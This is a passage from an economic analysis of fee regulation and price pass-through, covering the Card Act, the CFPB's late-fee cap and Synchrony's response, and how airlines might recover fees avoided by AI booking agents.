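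Even so, Nelson estimates that average prices fell and that customers as a group gained at every level of credit score. Part of the gain came out of banks' profits, and part was a kind of insurance, because people whose finances got worse could keep the rate they had. The gains depended on banks' high profit margins before the law, which were over 40% for a typical customer with a poor credit score. With much lower margins, the gains would have shrunk or turned into losses. Similarly, in the two-year example, customers keep the saving only if firms had not already handed back the later profit as discounts.

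The law may have weakened competition in another way. *Does the Card Act Affect Price Responsiveness?*, which compares consumer card offers with small-business ones, found that after the law, card companies responded less to changes in rivals' interest rates, especially cuts. A bank that cannot raise the rate later has less to gain from matching a low offer now.

A more recent attempt to cut fees shows that firms can respond before they lose any money. In March 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, announced an $8 cap on credit card late fees. A month later Synchrony, the largest American issuer of store-branded cards, added new fees and raised its interest rates to make up for the income it expected to lose. A federal judge threw out the cap in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Card Late Fee Cap Tossed After CFPB, Banking Groups’ Deal* (2025).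 Synchrony's chief executive said the company had no plans to reverse the increases, as American Banker's *Synchrony breathes sigh of relief after CFPB rule's demise* reported.

One company's decision suggests that insurers could raise introductory prices because they expect agents to spread, and keep them high if agents spread more slowly than expected. It does not show how much the industry recovered.

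### Airline fees

*Agentic AI and Airline Pricing*, a second simulation from 2026, by Khaled Abdelghany and Ahmed Abdelghany, models airlines that add fees during booking. As booking software spreads, the airlines collect these fees only from people who still book for themselves, according to Huang and Xiao.

If airlines raised every fare to replace the lost income, non-users would pay more, as they do in the two-year example. Airlines would probably recover most of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues compared ticket prices with fuel costs over 65 quarters and found that fares rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar of fuel cost per passenger. They therefore predict that a ban on baggage fees would raise fares by the full amount of the lost fees, though their data also fit a pass-through rate as low as 0.71.

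In the rental market, non-users avoided most of this burden because firms cut the fees for everyone. An airline has less reason to cut a baggage fee, because many passengers want the service it pays for. An agent can untick a preselected seat or travel insurance, but its user still has to pay to bring a suitcase.
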